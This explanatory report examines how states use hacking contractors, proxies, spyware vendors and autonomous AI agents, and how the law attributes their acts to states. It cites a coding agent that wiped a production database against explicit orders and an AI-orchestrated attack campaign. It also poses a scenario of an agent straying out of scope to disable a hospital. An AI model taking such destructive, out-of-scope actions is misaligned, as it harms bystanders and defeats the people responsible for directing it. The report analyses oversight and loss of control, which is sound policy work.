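# State contractors, proxies and autonomous offensive cyber agents: deniability, oversight and loss of control

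## What state hacking contractors and autonomous cyber agents are

State hacking is unauthorised entry into computer systems by a government or for its benefit, usually to spy and sometimes to do damage. In the decade or so to late 2016, the number of states developing offensive capabilities rose from roughly half a dozen to more than thirty, according to Maurer (2019), in *Cyberspace and International Relations*. Governments employ their own hackers in intelligence agencies and military commands, but many also rely on outsiders. These outsiders, called proxies, are companies, criminal groups or bands of volunteers whose hacking a state knowingly orders, supports or tolerates for its own benefit. A contractor is a proxy working under a paid agreement. Some hackers have recently begun to hand much of the work to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out the steps of an intrusion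 once someone gives them a task.

States use outside hackers partly because those hackers often had the skills first and many governments struggle to recruit, as Mannan points out in *Projecting Power*. A less ordinary reason is plausible deniability, a state's ability to deny an operation because no public evidence ties it firmly to the act. Deniability depends on how difficult it is to establish who was responsible, a process called attribution. Attribution can be technical, identifying the operator, or legal, determining whether a state is responsible for what the operator did. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars*, the security scholar William Akoto adds that even states with excellent hackers of their own have a reason to use proxies, because doing so keeps their best capabilities hidden from adversaries.

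### What a state can hand over

An offensive operation has two components, access (getting into a system) and payload (what the intruder's code or commands do there). Tim Maurer writes in *Cyber Mercenaries*, the 2018 book that supplies most of the field's vocabulary, that proxies can develop, contribute to or carry out any part of an operation. Dividing the work into more specific jobs helps with questions of oversight, because some jobs leave much more of the decision to an official than others.

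| Job | What the outsider provides | What an official still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Knowledge of a weakness in software | Whether to use it, and against whom |
| Building tools | Software for breaking in, copying data or doing damage | Whether to use it, and against whom, if government staff run it |
| Gaining access | A way into a particular system | What happens once inside, and perhaps which system |
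| Running an operation | The whole intrusion, from entry to result | The goal, plus any limits that someone sets and checks |
| Selling stolen data | Files the outsider has already taken | Whether to buy |

The important distinction is between building a tool and gaining access. A firm may sell an exploit, which is code that uses a software flaw to break into a system, or a zero-day exploit, which uses a flaw unknown to the software's maker. In either case, nothing happens to a target until a government employee uses the exploit, though the distinction is less clear when the vendor also hosts or services the tool. A contractor that provides access has already broken into somebody's computer. If the contractor sells stolen data, the government may not have chosen the victim at all. Such sales date back to at least 1986, when German hackers searched thousands of US computer files and sold what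 they found to the KGB.

What an operation does matters as much as who carries it out. Espionage copies information and, if it goes well, changes nothing on the target's machines. A disruptive operation alters data or makes systems unavailable. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, manipulated data. A cruder method is to flood a bank's website with traffic until it fails. Mistakes in disruptive operations can harm people who have no part in the conflict, while those in espionage mostly expose the spy.

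Maurer argues that beyond a fairly low threshold, more skill mainly makes a hacker stealthier, more persistent and more precise. He wrote for Good Authority that a less sophisticated hacker can be the greater risk because the hacker's code is more likely to spread beyond its target. Industrial control systems are the main exception, because seriously damaging them takes detailed knowledge of the plant, and a spy who can read a system's files often cannot sabotage it.

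The victim, however, cannot easily tell the two apart at first. Maurer warns that a government that finds a persistent intruder in its electrical grid could raise its military alert level, and that others could misread the alert in turn. An operation therefore needs a defined scope, meaning its authorised targets, actions and effects.

### Delegation, orchestration and sanctioning

Maurer sorts the relationships between states and proxies by how tightly the state holds on:

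- In delegation, the state hands over a task and keeps effective control of whoever does it, as US Cyber Command does with the firms it hires.
- In orchestration, the state gives money or other support to a group that already shares its aims, as Iran did from 2012 with students who had previously hacked on their own account.
- In sanctioning, the state knows about the hacking and lets it continue, as Russia did in 2007 when a pro-Russian youth movement cut Estonians off from banks, newspapers and government websites.

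"Sanctioning" here means allowing, and has nothing to do with penalties. Toleration is the plainer word.

These categories lie on a spectrum, and the same case can be classified differently. Mannan classifies the Estonian attack as sanctioning, while Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, associates it with "Blitz Orchestration", Maurer's term for the rapid mobilisation of patriotic hackers. Countries also move between categories. In Maurer's account, China tolerated its hackers under Jiang Zemin, orchestrated them under Hu Jintao and has mostly delegated to them under Xi Jinping.

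Delegation is the form that matters most for contractors, and the American version is the strictest Maurer describes. Cyber Command requires a firm to be US-owned or to hold a special government determination in its favour. Staff on the work must be US citizens with top secret clearance and may not work remotely. Some work in the same building as their government counterparts. A contractor who sends work abroad or discloses secrets risks civil penalties or arrest.

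Weber doubts that the US model is as neutral and businesslike as Maurer makes it sound, since requiring citizenship and a clearance already selects for allegiance. American security firms are also slow to publish reports on American or European hacking groups, even though no contract requires them to hold back. Weber seems right, which means some of the control in the US model comes from shared loyalty, and the same contract would not provide that part of the control over a different kind of supplier.

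Akoto studied more than 100 hacker groups and their state sponsors and found that proxies are rare where voters can hold leaders to account, but that legislative and regulatory oversight does significantly less to curb their use. This finding may not apply to cleared defence firms, which Akoto calls "nontraditional" proxies. If it does, it is worrying, because oversight of contractors relies heavily on legislative committees and regulators.

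### Why outsiders are hard to control

Economists and political scientists call the underlying difficulty the principal-agent problem. A principal gets someone else, the agent, to do something, but the agent has different interests and the principal cannot see everything the agent does. ("Agent" here means a person or firm, not an AI.) The principal also needs some way to punish an agent who lets them down, and secrecy makes all of these problems worse.

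A state and the contractor it hires have different interests. The state may want covert access to one ministry's network, for example, while the contractor wants to be paid, to win the next contract and possibly to sell the same access twice. Canfil (2016) argues in *Honing Cyber Attribution* that hackers who disagree with a government's policy cost more to enlist, and that they follow their own agendas when the incentives are too weak. An agency hiring for a covert job can do little public bidding or checking with previous customers, so it picks from a small pool and knows less about each candidate than an ordinary buyer would.

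Officials also face the problem of hidden action, because they read the contractor's reports but do not see the hacking itself. Auditors, journalists and angry customers watch most other suppliers, but the victim of a covert intrusion may never learn that it happened. Worse, a state that values deniability has a reason not to monitor its contractors, because each instruction and progress report is another record connecting it to the act. Canfil describes a trade-off in which the help that makes a proxy more effective also makes the sponsor easier to identify, and the legal tests of state responsibility depend largely on how far the state directed or controlled the hackers.

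Deniability weakens a government's ability to punish contractors more than it weakens other forms of control. The government can stop paying them, but a trial may expose the operation, and a contractor who knows what the state ordered can use that knowledge to bargain. If the government has spent years claiming it cannot find certain hackers, suddenly arresting them would undermine that claim.

The standard remedies are to screen agents, monitor them and hire several so that they compete. All three leave traces that make the state's involvement harder to deny. Maurer thinks states should tighten control anyway, in their own interest, because loosely controlled proxies can escalate a conflict and spread dangerous capabilities.

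Canfil is more optimistic, concluding that delegation is worthwhile in fewer situations than most people assume. It works best when hackers are both skilled and sympathetic, because then the state only has to decline to prosecute them. Hacking a well-defended target takes so much state help that the state might as well do the job itself. These conclusions come from a formal model, though, and Canfil makes an exception for states that lack in-house expertise and can offer money or a cause. That exception could be large, because many governments are short of talent.

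### How much an AI agent decides

An autonomous offensive cyber agent is an AI system that plans and carries out the steps of an intrusion or disruption with little or no human direction once it has been given a task. It is usually a large language model connected to software tools that let it run commands. Agents vary in how autonomous they are, and the useful measure is which decisions are left to a person.

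*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a very capable agent can stop and ask before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended. Three points on the scale matter most for hacking.

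At the lowest level of autonomy, a human hacker decides each step, and the software only suggests commands or drafts code. The hacker has a better tool, but existing supervision of the hacker still works about as well as before.

At a higher level of autonomy, a human gives a handful of approvals per campaign. The Decoder's *Anthropic uncovers first large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack targeting 30 organizations* describes a case in which the attackers automated 80 to 90 percent of the work and people stepped in at a few critical decision points. A few well-placed approvals could in principle provide enough oversight, but Feng and colleagues warn that people who approve things all day stop reading them, and that the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

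At the highest level of autonomy, the user sets only the goal. They can read activity logs but cannot steer the agent, and their only control is an emergency off-switch. The switch is of little use unless someone is watching closely enough to know when to press it.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) examined 47 offensive systems built by researchers and placed 39 of them, or 83 percent, at the highest level of its own autonomy scale, where no human approval is required. Among 35 defensive systems, about 86 percent kept some kind of approval step. The offensive figure probably overstates how much autonomy an intelligence agency would accept on a live network, because prototypes aimed at practice targets have little need for an approver. It still suggests that anyone who adapts such a design will have to add a step for human approval.

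### Degrees of lost control

Loss of control here means that those responsible for an AI agent can no longer direct, limit or stop it, whether temporarily or permanently. Official definitions differ on whether a temporary loss counts. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert review, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a coding agent that wiped a production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. The European definition can cover that incident, but the International AI Safety Report's cannot, because control was easy to regain.

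Researchers at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research grade loss-of-control events by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm) instead of using a single definition.

Deviation is the mildest degree of loss of control, causing some harm or inconvenience that is fairly easy to contain. A hacking agent that strays into a network outside its scope, until an operator notices and stops it, would normally count as deviation. Bounded loss of control means great damage that people can still contain, though perhaps with great difficulty or expense. For example, an agent built to disrupt a military network might spread into hospitals and take weeks to remove. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and human extinction is the standard example. The two lower degrees are the realistic concerns for supervising contractors.

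The boundary between those two is about $1.4 billion in economic damage. Stix and colleagues adapted it from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The assessment used a lower threshold of $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. An agent that caused a $500 million blackout would therefore count as a national-level event under the 2011 assessment but only as a deviation on the playbook's scale.

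The playbook also uses a single economic estimate for both severity and persistence, because better data is lacking. An agent that hid for a year in a foreign ministry's network, beyond its operator's reach but without measurable economic cost, would score close to zero on both, even though its operator would have lost control in any ordinary sense. The playbook acknowledges that its boundaries are not exact and that cost may be an imperfect proxy. Cost seems a poor proxy for espionage, and the three degrees are more useful as vocabulary than as measurements.

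### A contractor and an AI agent together

A government employee who hacks on orders belongs to the same organisation as the official who gave the order. A contractor adds a layer between the state and the hack, and an AI agent run by that contractor adds another. This report examines what happens to oversight when both are present.

A state's control over its contractors may weaken when they use autonomous agents, because citizenship rules, clearances, shared offices and the threat of arrest work only on people. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the approver is whoever uses the agent. Here that is the firm's employee, so the "human in the loop" may be someone no official supervises. The firm may also hold the off-switch, and the state could then be unable to stop an operation that the contractor still controls, which is the familiar principal-agent problem. Autonomous agents add the risk that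 the contractor itself loses control, and the principal-agent problem would make this worse because the firm would have strong commercial reasons to keep quiet about it.

AI agents might also make contractors easier to supervise. An agent does not take side jobs from criminal gangs, and its developers can build it to record every command, which gives a fuller record than freelance hackers provide. If those records reached the official who authorised the operation, a contractor with an agent might be easier to supervise than one without. The company that trained the agent's underlying AI model may also be able to see some of the activity, and it may be neither the contractor nor answerable to the state that hired the contractor.

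## Hackers a government can disown, and when the law holds it responsible (1986–2018)

In 1986 the KGB bought American files from German hackers it had not needed to train. In June of that year the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, ruled on how closely a government must control outsiders before it is legally responsible for what they do. The case concerned guerrillas in Nicaragua, but lawyers still cite it when a state hires or tolerates hackers.

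### Why governments used outsiders

Outside hackers are cheap. William Akoto, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that sophisticated attack tools are sold online and hackers hire themselves out by the hour, so even the poorest states can afford serious operations. Outsiders also save time. A military hacking unit can take years to build, whereas proxies let a state deploy new capabilities quickly, as Maurer argued in *Here's How Hostile States Are Hiding Behind 'Independent' Hackers* (2018). Iran is the usual example. After protests spread over the internet and Stuxnet damaged its nuclear programme, the government caught up fast, in Mannan's account, partly by recruiting existing hacker groups.

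Some of the reasons are political. Voters turn against wars that kill their own soldiers, and a hacking campaign puts no soldiers at risk. Mannan adds that hackers who depend on the government are less likely to attack its agencies. Where hackers are popular at home, the government also avoids a backlash by not arresting them.

Deniability is hard to reconcile with these other motives because it requires the state to keep its distance. Akoto warns that this distance puts sponsors at risk, since hackers with little reason to obey may turn their skills and tools on the government that supported them.

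### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn, despite strong objections from Russia's government. Two nights of riots followed, mostly by young ethnic Russians. Hackers then attacked Estonian websites for more than three weeks, mainly by flooding them with traffic. At its peak, traffic to government institutions was nearly 400 times the normal volume. About 95 percent of the country's bank transactions were electronic, and the two largest banks, which together held more than three quarters of the market, each lost online service for an hour and a half or more at a time. Power and transport systems kept running.

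Who organised it is still in dispute. The early attackers were largely a crowd following instructions from Russian-language forums. Later waves were precisely timed and required money and expertise that an angry crowd would not have had. Some of the traffic came from addresses belonging to Russian state institutions, though attackers can fake an address. Two years later Konstantin Goloskokov, a member of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi, took credit. He described leading several dozen "IT specialists" who acted on their own and not for Nashi, according to The Moscow Times' *Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks*. Sergei Markov, a member of Russia's parliament, said his assistant had been responsible. Robert Coalson reported for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that Estonian defence officials remained certain Russia was behind the attacks, but played down Markov's story because the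 campaign had been too well coordinated for one mischievous hacker. Moscow denied any involvement.

Whatever Russia's role, the attacks hurt a NATO member that had displeased it, and Russia did not have to take responsibility for them. Estonia treated the attacks as crime and never seriously considered asking its allies to invoke collective defence. Russia could also block much of the investigation. In May Estonian prosecutors asked Russia for help identifying suspects from internet addresses and forum names. Russian prosecutors refused, saying the two countries' legal assistance treaty did not cover such searches, although they had granted similar requests before.

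Estonia's own law was nearly as unhelpful. Police could collect most communications data only for crimes that carried at least three years in prison, and computer crimes carried a maximum of one year. By the summer of 2009 the courts had convicted only one person, a student in Tallinn who had attacked the governing party's website, and fined him 17,500 kroons (about €1,120).

Nobody could keep a crowd like this to a list of targets. Attackers briefly blocked calls to the national emergency number. They also hit a web-hosting company and a business directory, possibly mistaking them for state services. Some Nashi activists continued after the dispute had cooled, and participants boasted about the attacks. If Moscow was only tolerating the attackers, it had no agreed limits to hold them to.

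### Two Iranian companies and the American banks

In the Iranian case, the alleged hackers worked for private companies and had managers. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Sealed Indictment* (2016) alleges that two computer security companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, worked for the Iranian government, including the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of the armed forces with its own intelligence role. Seven of their people allegedly flooded the websites of at least 46 financial institutions, most of them large American ones, on about 176 days between December 2011 and May 2013. From September 2012 the attacks came almost weekly, usually from Tuesday to Thursday during US business hours. On some days hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts, and the institutions spent tens of millions of dollars on repairs and defences.

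This was a cheap way for Iran to retaliate. Engadget's *Feds indict seven Iranians for hacking banks, NY state dam* (2016) reported the common belief that the attacks were a response to Stuxnet. ITSecTeam's leader allegedly managed intrusion projects on the government's behalf, and one of its hackers received credit towards his compulsory military service for the work. That credit must have cost the state almost nothing, but it was a poor choice if the state wanted deniability, since only a government can grant it.

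The companies' staff had habits that a careful intelligence service would have avoided, such as publicly claiming credit for attacks. Mersad's founders came from two hacking groups, one of which publicly claimed to work for the government. In February 2012, about a year after setting up the company, two of the founders used their old group's name to claim credit for breaking into NASA's servers and defacing about nine of its websites.

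A more worrying episode involved a small dam in Rye, New York. In August and September 2013, months after the bank attacks had ended, ITSecTeam's network manager, Hamid Firoozi, allegedly broke several times into the computer that controlled the dam. He could read the water levels and the state of the sluice gate. Normally he could have moved the gate too, but maintenance staff had disconnected it by hand without his knowledge. Prosecutors charged Firoozi alone with this intrusion and did not allege that anyone had ordered it. Mannan counts the dam among the operations carried out for the Revolutionary Guards, and that may be right. If it isn't, a contractor's employee could have left Iran to explain a physical attack on American infrastructure had the gate been connected.

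### The Yahoo breach, 2014–2016

In March 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and two criminal hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian FSB Officers And Their Criminal Conspirators For Hacking Yahoo* summarises the allegations. One of the hackers, Alexsey Belan, was already on the FBI's list of most wanted cyber criminals, and Interpol had issued a notice asking member countries, including Russia, to detain him. The officers, Dmitry Dokuchaev and Igor Sushchin, allegedly put him to work instead. Belan stole account data on more than 500 million Yahoo users, and the conspirators used it to enter at least 6,500 accounts. The victims included Russian journalists, Russian and American officials and staff of a Russian cybersecurity company. The officers' unit was the FBI's point of contact in Moscow for cybercrime.

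The FSB thus got the mail of people it wanted to read through a man who looked like an ordinary thief, because he was also one. While he had access, Belan searched users' mail for credit card and gift card numbers, redirected some of Yahoo's search traffic to earn commissions, and took the contacts of at least 30 million accounts for a spam campaign. It is hard to tell whether the officers had lost control of him or regarded the thefts as part of his pay. Prosecutors allege that the officers gave him information on FSB investigations and on how the service identifies hackers, which would have helped him avoid arrest. Either way, a scheme that touched 30 million accounts must have made it more likely that somebody would notice the intrusions into the 6,500 accounts.

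The officers did have one form of leverage over hackers like Belan. According to BloombergQuint's *Russian Agents Accused by U.S. of Masterminding Yahoo Hack*, the indictment describes Russian intelligence recruiting hackers by threatening to charge them if they refuse. Such charges make it easier to punish a deniable agent, because a trial for the hacker's other crimes need not expose the secret operation.

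No such threat worked on the second hacker, Karim Baratov, who lived in Canada. When a target had an account with another provider, Dokuchaev paid him for the password. Prosecutors said Baratov did not know he was working for a Russian spy agency, according to the Associated Press' *Hacker Gets 5 Years for Russian-Linked Yahoo Security Breach*. He admitted to hacking more than 11,000 accounts since 2010, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *International Hacker-For-Hire Who Conspired With And Aided Russian FSB Officers Sentenced*, and had agreed to try at least 80 for his FSB contact. The FSB's requests were thus a small share of his work, and he lived within easy reach of American law. Canadian police arrested him in March 2017, and in May 2018 a judge in San Francisco sentenced him to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

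### When an outsider's act becomes the state's

All these prosecutions were of individuals under national criminal law. Whether Russia or Iran was responsible as a state is a separate question, and any answer starts from *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a set of articles by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts. Courts treat much of the articles' content as binding custom, although they are not a treaty and the UN General Assembly only "took note" of them. A state is responsible for an act if the act breaches one of its international obligations and is legally attributable to it, meaning that it counts as the state's own conduct. Attribution matters because a victim state may take countermeasures, which would otherwise be unlawful, only against a responsible state.

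It can also be hard to show that an operation breached international law. The usual view is that international law does not forbid peacetime spying as such, so the Yahoo operation could be Russia's act without being a wrongful one. There is less doubt that destructive attacks are breaches.

Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whatever the organ's rank or function. This includes the conduct of the FSB officers. Showing that they had improper motives would not help Russia, because the International Law Commission treats motive as irrelevant when an official acts in an apparently official capacity. A state also cannot escape responsibility by denying official status in its own law to a body that in fact acts as one of its organs.

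Article 5 extends this to outsiders whom a state's law empowers to exercise "elements of the governmental authority". The International Law Commission's examples include a security firm under contract to guard prisoners and a railway company with police powers. The railway's policing counts as the state's act, but its ticket sales do not. Nobody has to show that the state controlled the firm's conduct. The category is narrow because the law must specifically authorise the firm to exercise public authority, not merely permit the activity. A court deciding what counts as governmental should consider, among other things, how far the firm is accountable to the government.

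Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what an organ, or a firm covered by Article 5, does in its official capacity, even when the organ or firm exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French citizen named Caire, failed, took him to a barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their position as officers. Spain's government had argued in 1898 that without such a rule, an injured country could seldom prove whether an official had been following orders. That argument could be made even more strongly about a secret contractor, but Article 7 applies only to organs and to firms with governmental authority.

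Everyone else comes under Article 8, which covers people who are in fact acting on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Baratov's work on the 80 accounts easily meets that test, but Belan's spam campaign does so only if the officers directed it as well. Article 11 covers conduct that a state later acknowledges and adopts as its own, as Iran's leaders did in 1979 when they endorsed the students holding American diplomats hostage. Governments that value deniability avoid doing this. Markov did nearly the opposite when he described the attacks on Estonia as a reaction from civil society.

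A state is responsible for what private people do only in these and a few rarer cases. The International Law Commission quotes a tribunal's requirement that a claimant identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". A cyber case therefore has to start with technical attribution.

### Effective control and overall control

"Control" in Article 8 could mean almost anything from signing cheques to picking each target, and two international courts have read it differently.

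In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held in 1986 that abuses by the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, were not American acts, even though the United States had financed, trained, armed and organised the rebels and helped choose their targets. For the abuses to count as American acts, the United States would have needed "effective control" of the particular operations in which they took place. The court did hold the United States responsible for the mines laid in Nicaragua's harbours, because the men who laid them were paid by a US agency and acted on its instructions. It also held the United States responsible for arming and training the contras, which was itself unlawful intervention.

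The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought this test too strict. In the Tadić appeal of 1999, it had to decide whether Bosnian Serb forces were fighting on behalf of Yugoslavia. It required only "overall control" of an organised group, meaning that the state equips or finances the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity. A state with that much control is responsible even for acts it never ordered. The tribunal still required specific instructions or later approval from the state for acts by lone individuals or unorganised groups.

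In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept the effective control test in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. The judges said the overall control test might be suitable for deciding whether a war is international, but it stretched state responsibility too far. They found that the massacre at Srebrenica was not Serbia's act, but that Serbia had broken its own duty to prevent genocide.

A good deal of state hacking falls between the two tests. In Mannan's summary, Maurer places delegation above both thresholds and orchestration below them, so the law would not attribute to Iran the acts of sympathetic hackers it supports. The bank attacks are less clear. If ITSecTeam's leader was managing projects that the government had commissioned, the government's instructions might be enough without proof of control, but a court would need to see those instructions. Maurer considers the legal standards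 of direction and control too high to be of much use in most situations that governments now face.

### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state can also be held responsible without proof that the hackers were working for anyone. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel. The International Court of Justice held in 1949 that Albania must have known of the mines and should have given a warning, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Every state has a duty, which lawyers call due diligence, not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate the rights of other states.

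In hacking cases, a breach of the duty of diligence is easier to prove than direct involvement. Estonia would have had to show only that Russia knew attacks were coming from its territory and did not do what it reasonably could to stop them, not that the Kremlin organised them. However, states do not agree on what the duty requires online. Mannan also points out that a state that breaches it is not held responsible for the operation itself, a much lighter verdict if the state was in fact behind the operation.

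The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the fullest attempt to apply these rules to hacking. Independent experts convened by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn wrote it, and it is not binding. It keeps the attribution rules almost unchanged. Article 5 covers a company with legal authority to conduct offensive operations for a government. For other hackers the test is effective control, so money, training and tools are not enough by themselves. The manual also applies due diligence, but only to operations with serious adverse consequences for another state. A state that knows or should know of such an operation must take all feasible measures to end it, though most of the experts did not think it had to monitor its networks in advance.

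### A hospital outside the scope

Suppose a ministry pays a firm to disrupt another country's military supply network. The contract covers only that network and explicitly excludes civilian systems. The firm gives the task to an AI agent, which then disables a civilian hospital's computers, although nobody at the ministry or the firm wanted this.

Under the 2001 articles, the conduct of people and organisations can be attributed to a state, but an AI agent is neither. The natural approach is to treat the agent as the firm's equipment and its actions as the firm's conduct, though a court might find this difficult if nobody at the firm chose or foresaw the target. If the agent is treated this way, whether the state is responsible depends mostly on how it set up its relationship with the firm.

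| Arrangement | Is the attack on the hospital the state's act? |
|---|---|
| A law empowers the firm to conduct such operations for the state | Yes, under Articles 5 and 7, even though it broke instructions |
| An ordinary contract, with officials directing the operation as it runs | Probably, under Article 8, because they controlled that operation |
| An ordinary contract that sets the target and leaves the rest to the firm | Probably not, if the attack clearly went beyond the job |
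| No contract, but the state knows of the firm's hacking and allows it | No, unless the state later adopts the act, though it may have breached its duty to stop the harm |

The first and third rows could describe the same firm and the same mistake. If a law empowers the firm, the ministry cannot rely on the exclusion of civilian systems, because Article 7 rules out that defence. If the firm has only a contract, the exclusion is the ministry's best evidence, and the dispute would be over whether the attack was incidental to the assigned job or clearly outside it. The victim might win if the hospital shared machines with the supply network, but the ministry would probably win if the agent had searched for a new target.

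This result changes when a state has effective control of an operation, because it then remains responsible even if the people carrying it out ignore a particular instruction. An official who watches the agent's actions, approves each new target and can switch it off looks very much like someone in control, while one who reads a report at the end of the month does not. The ministry's safest legal course is therefore to define the scope carefully and not monitor whether anyone keeps to it. Article 5 creates a similar incentive, since clear legal authority and real accountability to the government both make a firm's acts more likely to be attributed to the state.

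This does not always work. The ministry's own decisions are state conduct under Article 4, so hiring a reckless firm, or failing to act after learning of the damage, could itself be a breach, much as arming the contras was. If the attack took place during an armed conflict, the law of war would add duties, including special protection for hospitals. If a court extended the overall control test from armed groups to companies, a state that funds a firm and helps plan its operations might also be responsible when the firm exceeds its instructions. But the International Court of Justice has rejected that test for state responsibility, and each of the other arguments requires the victim to find out what the ministry and the firm kept secret.

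### Does deniability still work?

There is a good case that a state gains little by keeping its distance from the hackers it uses. Maurer wrote in 2018 that the question for the US government was less whether it could identify hackers than how long that would take and how much it was willing to disclose. The Iranian and Russian indictments support this by giving job titles, dates and accounts of who paid whom. When prosecutors unsealed the Iranian charges, John Carlin, then head of the Justice Department's national security division, mocked the idea of a "veil of cyber anonymity" in the department's press release, *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*. In the Modern War Institute article, Akoto counts at least 24 such indictments since 2014, against 93 foreigners accused of acting for a state.

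Iran denied the accusation, saying it had never had "dangerous actions in cyberspace on its agenda", according to a statement in The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks*. Few people can have believed this, and it is not clear that Iran needed them to. Nearly two years later all seven defendants were still at large. Of the four men charged over the Yahoo breach, only Baratov, the freelancer in Canada who apparently had not known who his client was, went to an American prison. The United States had sanctioned Belan in December 2016, but he was in Russia, which had already ignored one request to detain him.

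Akoto explains why governments usually face such minor consequences for hacking they can disown. An indictment needs evidence that prosecutors can show in public, and the best evidence may reveal how an intelligence agency got it. Arrests need the help of the country where the hackers live. Sanctions also hurt the state that imposes them, and they do little to change behaviour unless the target knows what would get them lifted. Indictments, arrests and sanctions do not establish that a state broke international law, and by 2018 no international court had held a state responsible for a cyber operation.

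So deniability protects a state from consequences better than it keeps the state from being publicly named. A formal distance between the state and the hackers gives the victim's government a reason to charge only a few individuals, which it may prefer to a confrontation anyway. Maurer also thought that attribution had become easier partly because hackers who fear few consequences can be careless. If he is right, the success of the indictments is a sign that hackers have little to fear from them, and modestly tougher penalties might mainly teach proxies to hide their activity better.

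## Spyware vendors: who runs the tool and who watches the vendor (2010–2026)

The FSB officers in the Yahoo case allegedly had to work with Belan, a wanted criminal, and put up with his spam. Governments with enough money can instead buy a finished product from spyware vendors, companies that sell them software for secretly reading phones or computers, usually with continuing support. The histories of Hacking Team, NSO Group and Intellexa suggest that such purchases are only a little easier to supervise than a freelancer like Belan, even though they involve a contract and often an export licence from the vendor's home country.

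Vendors say their products are for catching criminals and terrorists. *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (Deibert, 2026) says governments have also widely used them against journalists, lawyers, dissidents and opposition politicians. Ronald Deibert is an open critic of the industry who founded and directs the Citizen Lab, a research group that has investigated spyware for about 15 years. In 2021 the US government likewise found that two Israeli companies, NSO and Candiru, had supplied spyware to foreign governments that used it against officials, journalists, businesspeople, activists, academics and embassy workers.

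### Hacking Team's files

In 2015 intruders broke into Hacking Team, an Italian vendor, and exposed all of its internal data. The files included confidential information about its government clients around the world, the addresses of servers used for surveillance, emails, and details of contracts with intelligence units. A regulator might routinely want to know much of this about such a company, but the public learned it through the breach.

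A state that buys spyware to distance itself from an operation may end up easier to identify than if it had built its own tools. It has to trust the vendor, as well as itself, to protect its files, and one break-in at Hacking Team exposed the files of every customer. The Citizen Lab has also identified customers by mapping the servers behind the products of Hacking Team, NSO, Intellexa and others. Deibert argues that if an academic group can do this, a well-funded intelligence agency can do more.

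Insider theft is another risk. An NSO employee reportedly stole the company's source code and tried to sell it. Russian and Chinese hackers have obtained exploits from spyware vendors, although neither country was a customer.

### Who operates Pegasus?

NSO's main product, Pegasus, can take over a phone without the owner clicking on anything. It can then collect messages and locations and switch on the microphone and camera. In October 2019 WhatsApp and its parent company, Facebook (now Meta), sued NSO in California for using WhatsApp to send spyware to about 1,400 phones. The phones' owners were in 20 countries, according to the digital rights group Access Now.

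NSO denied hacking anyone. NTD's *Jury Awards Meta $168 Million in WhatsApp Spyware Case* quotes the company as saying that if anyone had installed Pegasus on those phones, "It would have been an agency of a sovereign government." NSO also said that its contracts allowed customers to target only suspected criminals and terrorists, and that it knew of no misuse. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group's alleged operation of spyware exposes more direct link* reports that a spokesman, Gil Lainer, said only clients operate the system and NSO's employees cannot see the intelligence it gathers.

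WhatsApp's lawyers used the sworn testimony of NSO's own staff to argue that "NSO's customers' role is minimal," in a filing quoted by The Record, a cybersecurity news site. One employee testified that a customer only had to enter a phone number and the system did the rest automatically.

Both accounts can be true. If the customer types a number and software does everything else, no NSO employee carries out the intrusion, and the government official who typed the number does little of it. NSO can truthfully say that the client operates the system, and WhatsApp that NSO's design determines everything that happens after the client picks a victim. Saying that someone "operates" the system implies that they perform the steps, but in this case software performed most of them.

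There is less doubt about what NSO did as a company. Its engineers reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software, built a way to deliver Pegasus through it, and rebuilt that method when WhatsApp's security fixes stopped it. According to Davis Polk, WhatsApp's law firm, NSO executives admitted at trial that the company had used WhatsApp to install spyware on up to tens of thousands of devices and had continued after WhatsApp sued. Meta's *Winning the Fight Against Spyware Merchant NSO* (2025) reports that NSO also acknowledged spending tens of millions of dollars a year developing ways to install its spyware. NSO's head of research replied "this is our business" when a lawyer asked whether the company still put effort into getting around WhatsApp's security.

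NSO had also cut off 10 government customers for abusing Pegasus, according to TechCrunch's *Eight things we learned from WhatsApp vs. NSO Group spyware lawsuit*, which adds that the case identified Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan as customers. The cut-offs show that the company could stop a customer when it wanted to, and they cast some doubt on the claim to know nothing of misuse. They do not prove that NSO watched its customers, since it could have learned of abuse from a newspaper and then ended the service.

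### The 2024 ruling and the 2025 damages

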